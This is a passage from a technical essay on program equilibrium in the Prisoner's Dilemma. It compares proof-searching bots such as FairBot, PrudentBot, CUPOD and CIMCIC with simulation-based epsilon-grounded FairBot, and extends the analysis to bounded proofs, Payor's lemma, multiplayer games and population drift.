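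About 96,000 of the lines concern proof expansion. Critch and colleagues had assumed that expansion is linear. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for their system. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most a power of lg k, and k eventually outgrows any power of lg k. Two copies of FairBot_k, which they call DupocBot, therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k, without any unproved assumption about expansion.

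The weaker bound makes the numbers much larger. If we ignore constants, k stays above (lg k)^16 only once it exceeds about 3.5 × 10^32. If expansion were of degree 16, we could choose f(k) = (lg k)^17 in Critch's formula, and an opponent of 1,000 characters would require an allowance of 6 × 10^51 characters instead of 6 million. These figures come from an upper bound, so the lengths actually needed may be much smaller. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not calculate it.

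### Proving that a search fails

FairBot_k may have to predict an opponent that also searches for proofs. If the opponent's action depends on its search failing, FairBot_k needs a proof that the opponent will find no proof within its own length limit. Such a proof exists whenever the search fails, because there are finitely many texts to check, but it may be longer than k characters.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system cannot do this, so the search fails and the program defects. The statement that the program defects is therefore true, but the system has no proof of it within k characters.

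The same difficulty arises when FairBot_k plays CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot defects if and only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. FairBot_k's text is different, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k has to prove within k characters that this search fails.

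The system can easily prove that the two texts differ, but that alone doesn't show that the search fails. The system would also have to rule out a proof of at most k characters that the texts are the same. Such a proof would make the system contradict itself, so FairBot_k needs to show that the system cannot prove a contradiction in about k characters or fewer.

For any particular n, the proof system can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not forbid this, because it concerns contradictions of every length. According to Duclaux and colleagues, earlier work by Friedman and Pudlák shows that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. As far as they know, nobody has determined whether about n symbols are enough. They call this the bounded consistency problem, and prove that if FairBot_k finds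 the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then about n symbols are enough.

The outcome of the match therefore remains open. If the proof fits within the search limit, both programs cooperate and both owners get 2. If it doesn't, FairBot_k defects, its owner gets 3 and CupodTrollBot's owner gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main comparison, including FairBot_k against CUPOD. The other nine depend on questions like this one.

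CupodTrollBot's owner could avoid the problem by having it compare the two texts instead of searching for a proof that they are the same. For large k, the rewritten program would take the same action as the original against every opponent. A short record of the comparison would prove that it cooperates with FairBot_k, so FairBot_k would cooperate too. If the proof about the original is too long for FairBot_k to find, FairBot_k responds differently to two programs that always act alike.

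PrudentBot has a more serious problem. To cooperate with FairBot_k, it has to prove that FairBot_k's search fails against DefectBot. If the searches are unlimited, it can prove this in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when searches are limited, a stronger proof system no longer solves the problem, and only a larger limit can help.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that looks for both of its proofs within k characters, and work out the outcomes of its games for large k. Under our payoff table, its owner and the opponent's owner get the following.

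| Bounded PrudentBot against | If the proofs about failed searches fit | If they do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot_k | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| a copy of itself | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the proofs do not fit within the length limit, the bounded PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it against, including a copy of itself. A larger limit for the test against DefectBot might help, because PrudentBot can always prove that FairBot_k's search fails if it is allowed a long enough proof. But FairBot_k would then have to prove, in at most k characters, that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds.

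## Do programs built on different principles cooperate with each other?

FairBot and PrudentBot both search for proofs, so their cooperation might depend on using the same method. Another programmer could reasonably choose to run the opponent's program instead and see what it does. Two programs that simply simulate each other never finish, but adding a small random element solves this.

### A program that simulates its opponent

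Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed epsilon-grounded FairBot:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
    with probability epsilon:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on this program's code
        return the action that the opponent picks
```

Suppose both players submit this program with epsilon (ε) set to 0.05. Row's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which also cooperates immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs Row's program again. The probability that this chain is still going after n programs is 0.95^n, which is about 0.6 for n = 10 and 0.006 for n = 100. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average the chain contains 1/ε programs, which is 20 here.

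The last program in the chain cooperates without running anything. Each earlier program copies the action of the program it ran, so Row's program cooperates. The same happens when Column's program runs, so both owners get 2. Chance affects how long the programs take but not what they do. The two programs can use different values of ε, and the chain ends as long as at least one value is above zero.

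Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, a simulation takes the place of the previous round. The method is harder to use with more than two players, because a program that simulates several opponents may start so many simulations that they never all finish.

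### How large can epsilon be?

A large ε keeps the chain short, but the program then often cooperates without checking its opponent. If ε is too large, the opponent's owner does better by defecting.

In our payoff table, the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 to a player, whatever the player does, and the player's own cooperation costs 1. Suppose Row submits a program X that cooperates with probability c, and Column submits epsilon-grounded FairBot. X receives the same input in Column's simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave well only when Column's program is testing it. Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, which gives Row an expected payoff of

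1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with c, so Row does best by always cooperating and gets 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, Row gets 2 whatever X does. If ε is above 1/2, Row does best by always defecting. With ε = 0.6, for example, DefectBot would get 2.2. The largest safe value of ε is therefore 1/2.

In his 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld uses a different payoff table, in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent's cooperation is then worth 3 instead of 2, and Row's expected payoff is

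1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This gives his stated limit of 2/3. The incentive to defect is weaker in his table because a program that defects gives up more when its opponent copies it.

Even with a safe ε, the program can still be exploited slightly. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so its owner gets 0.95 on average and DefectBot's owner gets 1.1. No opponent can push the owner's average below 1 − ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the simulation. With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.001, but two copies run a chain of 1,000 programs on average.

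### Cooperating if cooperation implies cooperation

FairBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues proposed a program that requires only a conditional statement. They call it CIMCIC, for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation":

```
CIMCIC(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC cooperates with the opponent,
                  then the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC":
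        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only when PA proves the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates." If PA is sound, that statement is true, so the opponent cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

Critch and colleagues use the bounded version of Löb's theorem to prove that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other. They note that one might expect a stand-off instead, since each is prepared to cooperate only if this would make the other cooperate. Exact copies don't need the theorem, because the statement they have to prove is "if CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC, then CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC", which is true of any program. The theorem is needed when the two CIMCICs have different texts. A proof that both cooperate would give each program the conditional statement it searches for, so both would cooperate,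 and Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

With unlimited proof search, CIMCIC acts as FairBot does, despite its weaker requirement. On the chain of worlds, both cooperate at world 0 and continue to cooperate as long as the opponent does. At the first world where the opponent defects, CIMCIC is still cooperating, so its conditional statement is false there and it defects at every higher world, as does FairBot. With a limit on proof length, the two can differ, because the conditional statement may have a shorter proof than the statement FairBot must prove.

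### Four programs that cooperate in every pairing

The four programs are FairBot, CIMCIC, epsilon-grounded FairBot and a version of PrudentBot with an adjustable test. Oesterheld proved that any two of them cooperate, including two copies of the same program, if PrudentBot's test is not too strict. If ε is within the safe range, no program can average more than 2 against any of the four, so each of the ten pairings is also a program equilibrium.

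FairBot looks for a proof, while epsilon-grounded FairBot runs a simulation. Let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with epsilon-grounded FairBot", and let B be "epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random draw". PA can prove each line below.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | If PA proves that epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. |
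| 2 | A → B | If FairBot cooperates, epsilon-grounded FairBot does too, either immediately or by copying FairBot. |
| 3 | □B → B | This combines lines 1 and 2. |
| 4 | B | Epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, by Löb's theorem. |
| 5 | □B | PA has just proved B. |
| 6 | A | FairBot cooperates, by lines 1 and 5. |

Line 2 is about a program that acts partly at random, whereas PA's statements are about whole numbers. Oesterheld deals with this by treating the random choices as an extra input, a string of zeros and ones. If ε is 1/16, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first four digits are all zero. A proof in PA then needs only two cases, one where the string starts with four zeros and one where it doesn't.

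The proof works for any ε, even zero. FairBot reads its opponent's code but never runs it, so the two programs can't simulate each other forever. Oesterheld explains the result by comparing playing against epsilon-grounded FairBot to playing against a copy of oneself. FairBot's action determines what both programs do, except when epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately.

CIMCIC cooperates with epsilon-grounded FairBot for a simpler reason. It needs a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates", the counterpart of line 2. PA can prove this directly from the code of epsilon-grounded FairBot, without Löb's theorem.

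Programs that search for proofs can also make random choices. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least some probability q, and then cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9 and the proof search is long enough, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

### How strict can PrudentBot's test be?

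The original PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Epsilon-grounded FairBot fails this test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes the test to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ = 1 gives the original test.

Epsilon-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. If θ is at most 1 − ε, it passes PrudentBot's test, and the rest of the proof is the same as for FairBot. If θ is higher and PA+1 is consistent, PA+1 cannot prove that it passes, so PrudentBot defects.

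With ε = 0.05, for example, epsilon-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot 95% of the time. If θ is 0.9, it passes PrudentBot's test and both owners get 2. If θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and epsilon-grounded FairBot copies the defection 95% of the time. PrudentBot's owner then gets 1.1 on average and the other owner gets 0.95, so the stricter test leaves both worse off.

The two programs also cooperate when θ is exactly 1 − ε, because the test requires a probability of *at least* θ. According to Oesterheld's Proposition 10, PrudentBot defects in this case, but according to both its proof and the note's main theorem, the programs cooperate.

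PrudentBot's owner may not know which ε the other player will choose. Under our payoffs, no safe ε is above 1/2, so setting θ to 1/2 lets every safe version pass. CooperateBot fails the test for any θ above zero, because it never defects against DefectBot. With a low θ, however, PrudentBot also cooperates with some programs it could have exploited.

### Do the pairings survive a limit on proof length?

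Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, but FairBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot still cooperate when proofs are limited to k characters, if k is large enough. This is because replacing the box in line 3 with "has a proof of at most k characters" gives the line the form that Critch's bounded theorem requires. However, epsilon-grounded FairBot usually has to run FairBot_k's entire search to find out what FairBot_k does, so simulation is fast only if the opponent's program is fast.

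A limit causes more trouble for PrudentBot. As with FairBot_k, PrudentBot may be unable to prove within the limit that CIMCIC's search fails against DefectBot, so Duclaux and colleagues also leave its match with CIMCIC undecided.

Epsilon-grounded FairBot avoids this difficulty because it doesn't search for proofs. A short proof can show that it copies DefectBot's defection with probability 1 − ε, and this proof doesn't get longer as k increases. A bounded PrudentBot with θ at most 1 − ε can therefore cooperate with epsilon-grounded FairBot for large k, even if it defects against a copy of itself.

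CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the four programs, with or without a limit. Against FairBot, CIMCIC or PrudentBot, both owners get 1. Against epsilon-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, CliqueBot's owner gets 1.1 and the other owner gets 0.95.

### A cooperative default can backfire

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It never exploits a cooperating opponent, but two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, and FairBot exploits it. For large k, CUPOD gives the owners the following payoffs.

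| CUPOD against | CUPOD's owner | Opponent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| a copy of itself | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 0 | 3 |

With unlimited proof search, the chain of worlds shows what happens between FairBot and CUPOD:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | C | D | D | D | defects |
| CUPOD against FairBot | D | C | C | C | cooperates |

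At world 0, every statement is provable, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. Because CUPOD defects at world 0, FairBot defects at every higher world. CUPOD cooperates at those higher worlds, since FairBot's cooperation at world 0 means there is no proof that FairBot defects.

Each row is the other with C and D exchanged. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that when proof searches are limited, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The symmetry suggests an argument for this. If the two programs are mirror images, they should take opposite actions, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. Critch and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument. Exchanging the actions in FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code, but it doesn't exchange them inside the procedure that checks proofs, so one program might have a short proof available when the other doesn't.

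### Exchanging the two actions

Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in 2026. Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically because its axiom about the action symbols does not specify which symbol stands for 0 and which for 1.

If we exchange the two symbols throughout a valid proof in this system, we get a valid proof of the exchanged statement. The logical steps remain valid because they don't depend on which symbol appears. PA's axioms contain neither symbol, so they don't change. In the axiom about the actions, the exchange only reverses the order of the two possibilities, and the system includes the axiom in both orders. The new proof has the same length because every symbol counts equally.

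When FairBot_k and CUPOD_k play each other, they search for proofs of these statements:

- FairBot_k: "CUPOD_k cooperates with FairBot_k."
- CUPOD_k: "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD_k."

Swapping cooperation with defection also swaps FairBot_k with CUPOD_k, so it turns each statement into the other. Therefore, either both statements have a proof within k characters or neither does.

| | FairBot_k | CUPOD_k |
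|---|---|---|
| Both searches succeed | cooperates | defects |
| Both searches fail | defects | cooperates |

If both searches succeeded, FairBot_k would have proved that CUPOD_k cooperates when in fact it defects. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches fail. FairBot_k defects and its owner gets 3, while CUPOD_k cooperates and its owner gets 0. This holds for every k, whereas the results based on Löb's theorem require k to be large.

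The argument works only if exchanging the action symbols also exchanges the programs' names. A statement would normally refer to a program by its code number, which the exchange doesn't change. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the names of both FairBot_k and CUPOD_k from the smaller of their two code numbers and the two action symbols. The order of the symbols determines which program the name refers to, so exchanging them turns one name into the other.

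The proof depends on the symmetry of this system. If an axiom specified that cooperation is 0 and defection is 1, exchanging the symbols would make the axiom false, and the argument would no longer apply. Within the symmetric system, the result extends to other programs. Any program and its mirror image take opposite actions when they play each other, so they never both cooperate.

CUPOD can do better against epsilon-grounded FairBot, depending on what proof it looks for. Suppose it looks for a proof that its opponent is certain to defect. If ε is above zero, epsilon-grounded FairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so no such proof exists in a sound system. CUPOD therefore cooperates, epsilon-grounded FairBot copies it, and both owners get 2. Now suppose CUPOD accepts a proof that its opponent defects with probability at least 1 − ε. Such a proof would make CUPOD defect, and epsilon-grounded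 FairBot would then defect with probability exactly 1 − ε. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so CUPOD defects if it searches far enough.

### Corrections to the 2022 results

The same 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues introduced DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection"), which defects if it proves "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues present its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer.

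Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong for large k. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true no matter what the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give a proof of that statement, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that DIMCID defects.

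This argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so for any particular opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough, just as DefectBot would. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID's owner gets 3 and CooperateBot's owner gets 0, instead of 2 each. The 2022 results that DIMCID defects against its own copy and against CUPOD are still correct.

CIMCIC's condition is also true whenever CIMCIC defects, but this does no harm. A short enough proof that CIMCIC defects could be extended in a few steps to a proof of its condition within the length limit. CIMCIC would then cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such short proof, so Löb's theorem cannot produce the outcome it does for DIMCID.

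CIMCIC's mirror image is DIMDID, not DIMCID. DIMDID defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's defection. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as Critch and colleagues had expected DIMCID to do. When CIMCIC and DIMDID play each other, they take opposite actions because they are mirror images. Since CIMCIC can't be exploited, it defects while DIMDID cooperates.

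The result about DIMCID also answers another question from 2022, what happens when it plays FairBot. DIMCID defects, and FairBot, finding no proof that DIMCID cooperates, defects too. Duclaux and colleagues answered a further question from 2022, whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, by defining one.

They have only partly answered what happens between CUPOD and CIMCIC. Exchanging the actions doesn't help, because CUPOD is the mirror image of FairBot, not of CIMCIC. For large k, three outcomes remain possible:

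| Proof found within k characters | CUPOD's owner | CIMCIC's owner |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC proves that its cooperation implies CUPOD's | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects | 1 | 1 |
| Neither program finds its proof | 0 | 3 |

With unlimited search, neither program finds its proof, because CIMCIC acts like FairBot. With limited search, either program could find its proof only if the system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. This is the bounded consistency problem.

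## Does the method extend beyond two players and one good outcome?

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a proof-seeking program should obviously try to prove that the other program cooperates. Mutual cooperation is the only cell of the payoff table that both players prefer to mutual defection, so two programmers who have never spoken will choose the same goal for their programs. Once programs can make random choices, there are many outcomes that both players prefer to mutual defection, and the players rank them differently.

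### Two programs that hold out for the better deal

In the agreement described earlier, one player always cooperates and gets 1.6 on average, while the other cooperates with probability 0.8 and gets 2.2. Either player could take either role, and both arrangements are efficient, meaning no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Each player prefers the arrangement in which they get 2.2.

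Either owner can submit a program that accepts only the arrangement they prefer:

```
GreedyBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "the opponent always cooperates with GreedyBot":
        cooperate with probability 0.8, otherwise defect
    else:
        return Defect
```

If both players submit GreedyBot, each program searches for a proof that the other always cooperates. GreedyBot never cooperates with a probability above 0.8, so no such proof exists in a sound system. Both programs defect and each owner gets 1, even though each program could read all of the other's code. Translating one program into another language would not change this, because with proof search the outcome depends on what the owners insist on and not on how they write their programs.

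A more accommodating program, LenientBot, always cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.8, and otherwise defects. FairBot here cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent always cooperates. The cooperative results follow from Löb's theorem, as they do for two FairBots. The table gives Row's payoff first.

| Row submits | Column: GreedyBot | Column: FairBot | Column: LenientBot |
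|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.2, 1.6 |
| FairBot | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| LenientBot | 1.6, 2.2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against these three opponents, LenientBot never does worse than FairBot, and it gets 0.6 more against GreedyBot. But an owner who expects to face LenientBot does best by submitting GreedyBot. GreedyBot and LenientBot form a program equilibrium, as do two FairBots, so the owners still have to settle on one of these equilibria.

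### Modal agents in other games

Modal agents can play games with more than two actions if each action has its own formula and GL proves that exactly one of the formulas holds. However, some games have no equilibrium between such agents. In matching pennies, for example, each player picks heads or tails, and Row wins if the choices match. Otherwise, Column wins.

A modal agent changes its action only a finite number of times along the chain of worlds. Column can therefore submit an agent that, at each world, plays whatever would have beaten Row's agent at the world below. Once Row's agent settles on an action, Column's agent wins at every higher world. Column's agent must also stop adjusting at some point to be a modal agent, but Column can set that point late enough to beat any finite list of Row's agents. Even if Row picks an agent at random, Column can make their probability of winning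 as close to 1 as they like. Row can do the same to Column, so there is no equilibrium. If the agents themselves can flip coins, an equilibrium exists in which each agent plays heads half the time.

Raising the lone defector's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 10 creates another difficulty. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium and get 2 each, but the players would average 5 each if a coin decided which of them defects alone. Modal agents can produce this coin flip themselves. Row picks at random between two agents, one that cooperates at world 0 and one that defects there. An agent's action at world 0 need not affect its real action, so it can serve as a signal. Column's agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect based on this signal, and Row's agent does the opposite.

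This arrangement is not yet an equilibrium, because Column could submit DefectBot and get 10 every time. Row's agents must also check that Column's agent gives way when the coin favours Row, and Column's agents need a similar check. With such checks, there is an equilibrium that gives each player 5, but the owners have to choose at random from infinite lists of agents with higher and higher ranks. If there is any limit on the ranks, no equilibrium between deterministic modal agents gives either player more than 2.

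### Three programs that all wait for proof

We can extend our payoff table to a larger group by taking the 2 that a player's cooperation gives the opponent and dividing it equally among the other players. Everyone still gets 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, and a lone defector still gets 3.

A three-player version of FairBot cooperates if PA proves that both other programs cooperate. Let E be the statement "all three programs cooperate". As with two FairBots, PA can prove □E → E from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves E.

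Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) reaches the same outcome by another route, using a lemma by James Payor:

**If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.**

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof that the group will cooperate, then it will. The lemma then applies to groups that cooperate if they can prove that they are trustworthy.

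| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is a rule of ordinary logic, since anything implies a true statement. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption. |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy, by lines 2 and 3. |
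| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy, because PA has just proved line 4. |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates, by lines 3 and 5. |

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, this one uses neither a self-referential sentence ψ nor the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable.

A commenter on Critch's post gives an even shorter argument using possible worlds. Suppose x is false at some world. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is also false there, so at some lower world □x is true and x is false. The same argument applies to that world, so x is also false at some world below it. This is a contradiction, because □x means that x is true at all lower worlds.

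Critch's theorem lets the three programs use different proof systems, as long as each system extends PA. Write □_E for "all three systems prove". Each program cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three programs cooperate, so

□_E(□_E E → E) → E.

This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x. The lemma applies because its proof uses two rules of provability, and □_E obeys both.

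Critch estimates that his proof is about a third as long as one based on Löb's theorem, with 6 lines instead of 18. The 18 lines include the proof of Löb's theorem, so the difference is much smaller for anyone who already accepts the theorem. If all the programs use PA and search without limit, the two strategies lead to the same actions because, as *Comparing Payor and Löb* points out, □x and □(□x → x) are equivalent by Löb's theorem. A program that cooperates only if the group is provably trustworthy therefore cooperates only if PA proves that everyone cooperates, which makes it unexploitable if PA is sound.

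Payor's lemma may be more useful when programs act on probabilities instead of proofs. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* describes a logic of probabilities in which a version of the lemma holds, whereas Löb's theorem fails in theories of this kind. Each member of the group can require a different level of confidence. The members all cooperate if each does so once it is confident enough that the group is trustworthy. "Trustworthy" now means that the group cooperates if its confidence that it will cooperate is high enough for its most demanding member. No computer could calculate the probabilities this logic requires, and the author later called the post's framing somewhat confused.

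A limit on proof length creates a new risk that a program will cooperate with DefectBot. Suppose a program cooperates if a proof of at most k characters shows that "if my cooperation has a proof of at most m characters, my opponent cooperates". Against DefectBot, this conditional is true as long as the program's cooperation has no proof of at most m characters. If PA could prove within k characters that no such proof exists, the program would cooperate and its owner would get 0.

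A large enough m prevents this. If the program did cooperate, PA could prove it by checking the proof the program had found. If this second proof takes at most m characters, the conditional would be false. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* suggests making m larger than k by a constant. But in Critch's work on limited proof search, a proof that another proof exists can be several times as long as the original, so the gap between m and k would probably have to grow with k.

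Neither approach specifies what the programmers should put in place of E. *Comparing Payor and Löb* describes Critch's strategy as a fixed strategy for a known game, because the strategy requires a definition of "cooperation" in advance. If three programmers each define cooperation as the arrangement that suits them best, they have the same problem as the owners of two GreedyBots.

### Unanimity and punishment

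In large groups, players can lose a lot by requiring everyone to cooperate. Suppose nine owners in a group of ten submit programs that require unanimous cooperation, and the tenth submits DefectBot. All ten get 1. If the nine had cooperated anyway, they would have received about 1.78 each, and the defector would have received 3.

The programs could instead be written to cooperate if PA proves that at least eight of the other nine cooperate. Ten such programs all cooperate, but this is not an equilibrium, because any one owner could get 3 instead of 2 by submitting DefectBot. After that, none of the other nine owners can gain by changing their program, because a second defection would make everyone else defect. Every owner would prefer to be the one who defects, so the owners again face a bargaining problem.

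In other games, programs can use a similar rule to carry out a plan. Each program plays its part in the plan if PA proves that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If PA is sound and everyone prefers the plan to that equilibrium, no owner gains by submitting a different program.

An example in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if at least two do, everyone gets 9. If all three hire lawyers, no pirate can change the outcome alone, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The pirates can therefore get 10 each if each uses a program that cooperates when it proves that the other two cooperate, and otherwise hires a lawyer.

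The rule fails when the punishment has to target a particular player. In another game from the same paper, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, which does nothing, or transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3 or the reverse. If all cooperate, everyone gets 6. In every ordinary Nash equilibrium, players 2 and 3 both defect and get 16 between them, so at least one of them gets 8 or more. That player does better than the 6 from cooperation, so the threat of returning to the equilibrium is no deterrent.

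To deter player 2 from defecting, player 3 must defect in response and player 1 must take 3 from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. Player 1's program therefore has to work out who defected first. It can't do this by searching for a proof that players 2 and 3 both cooperate and seeing the search fail, because player 2's defection makes player 3 defect as well.

### Simulation with several players

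Epsilon-grounded FairBot has trouble with this game too. With three players, it would have to simulate two programs, each of which might simulate two more. If ε is 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, so the simulations tend to multiply and may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this. But if player 2 defects in player 1's simulation, player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for defecting in player 2's own simulation.

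*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.87, 0.02. The count is 3. The program runs every player's program on the list starting from 0.02, then from 0.87, then from 0.31. These shortened lists have counts of 0, 1 and 2. The results look like three rounds of a repeated game, so the program can identify who defected first and punish that player. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, because a shortened list of random numbers looks like any other.

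The programs stop with probability 1, but for small ε their average running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations so often. If they store and reuse the results, the average becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε. With shared random numbers, the programs can reach any payoffs the players could achieve by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

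If each program has its own private list instead, the method still works in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma for larger groups and the game in which player 1 can take 3 from another player. In the second game, player 2 or 3 gains 5 by defecting but then loses 6 to punishment with probability at least 1 − ε. All three players can therefore get 6 as long as ε is at most 1/6.

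The pirates cannot secure 10 each in this way. Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, depending on a number that comes just after the first one below ε. Shortening the list never removes this number, so all the simulations that another pirate runs show a defection or none of them do. Each of the other two therefore notices the deviation with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and the first pirate then gets 9. Otherwise the first pirate averages 13, from a 3/4 chance of 14 and a 1/4 chance of 10. The overall average is

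(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

The table shows which methods can sustain full cooperation in the three games.

| | Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma | Pirates | Game with targeted punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | yes | yes | yes |
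| Proof search, with a return to Nash equilibrium | yes | yes | no |
| Simulation with shared random numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulation with private random numbers | yes | no | yes |

Comparing texts works in all three because Tennenholtz's folk theorem holds for more than two players. If a pirate submits a different program, both of the others detect the change with certainty, even if the new program defects only some of the time. They also punish a pirate who has only added a comment, which would make no difference to simulation or proof search. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even if they use a more general method than the one above. Exactly which equilibria they can achieve is an open question.

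## Does the cooperation last when programs are replaced or partly hidden?

In a program equilibrium, an owner who switches to another program gains nothing, but may also lose nothing. If Column submits FairBot, for example, Row gets 2 with either FairBot or CooperateBot. An objection raised on LessWrong is that such switches eventually lead to mutual defection in a large population where owners keep copying and editing programs. CooperateBots can spread among FairBots by chance because both do equally well. Once CooperateBots are common, DefectBots exploit them and spread too.

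CooperateBots can't spread directly in a population of PrudentBots, because PrudentBots defect against them. But FairBots can spread among PrudentBots, and CooperateBots can then spread among the FairBots.

The exact comparison that makes CliqueBot fragile also prevents a population of CliqueBots from drifting like this. Every CliqueBot defects against a program with any other text, so that program immediately does worse and dies out.

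### How many CooperateBots are too many?

Duclaux and colleagues test ideas like this one using payoffs slightly different from ours. Mutual cooperation still gives each program 2 and a lone defector still gets 3, but mutual defection gives each program 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

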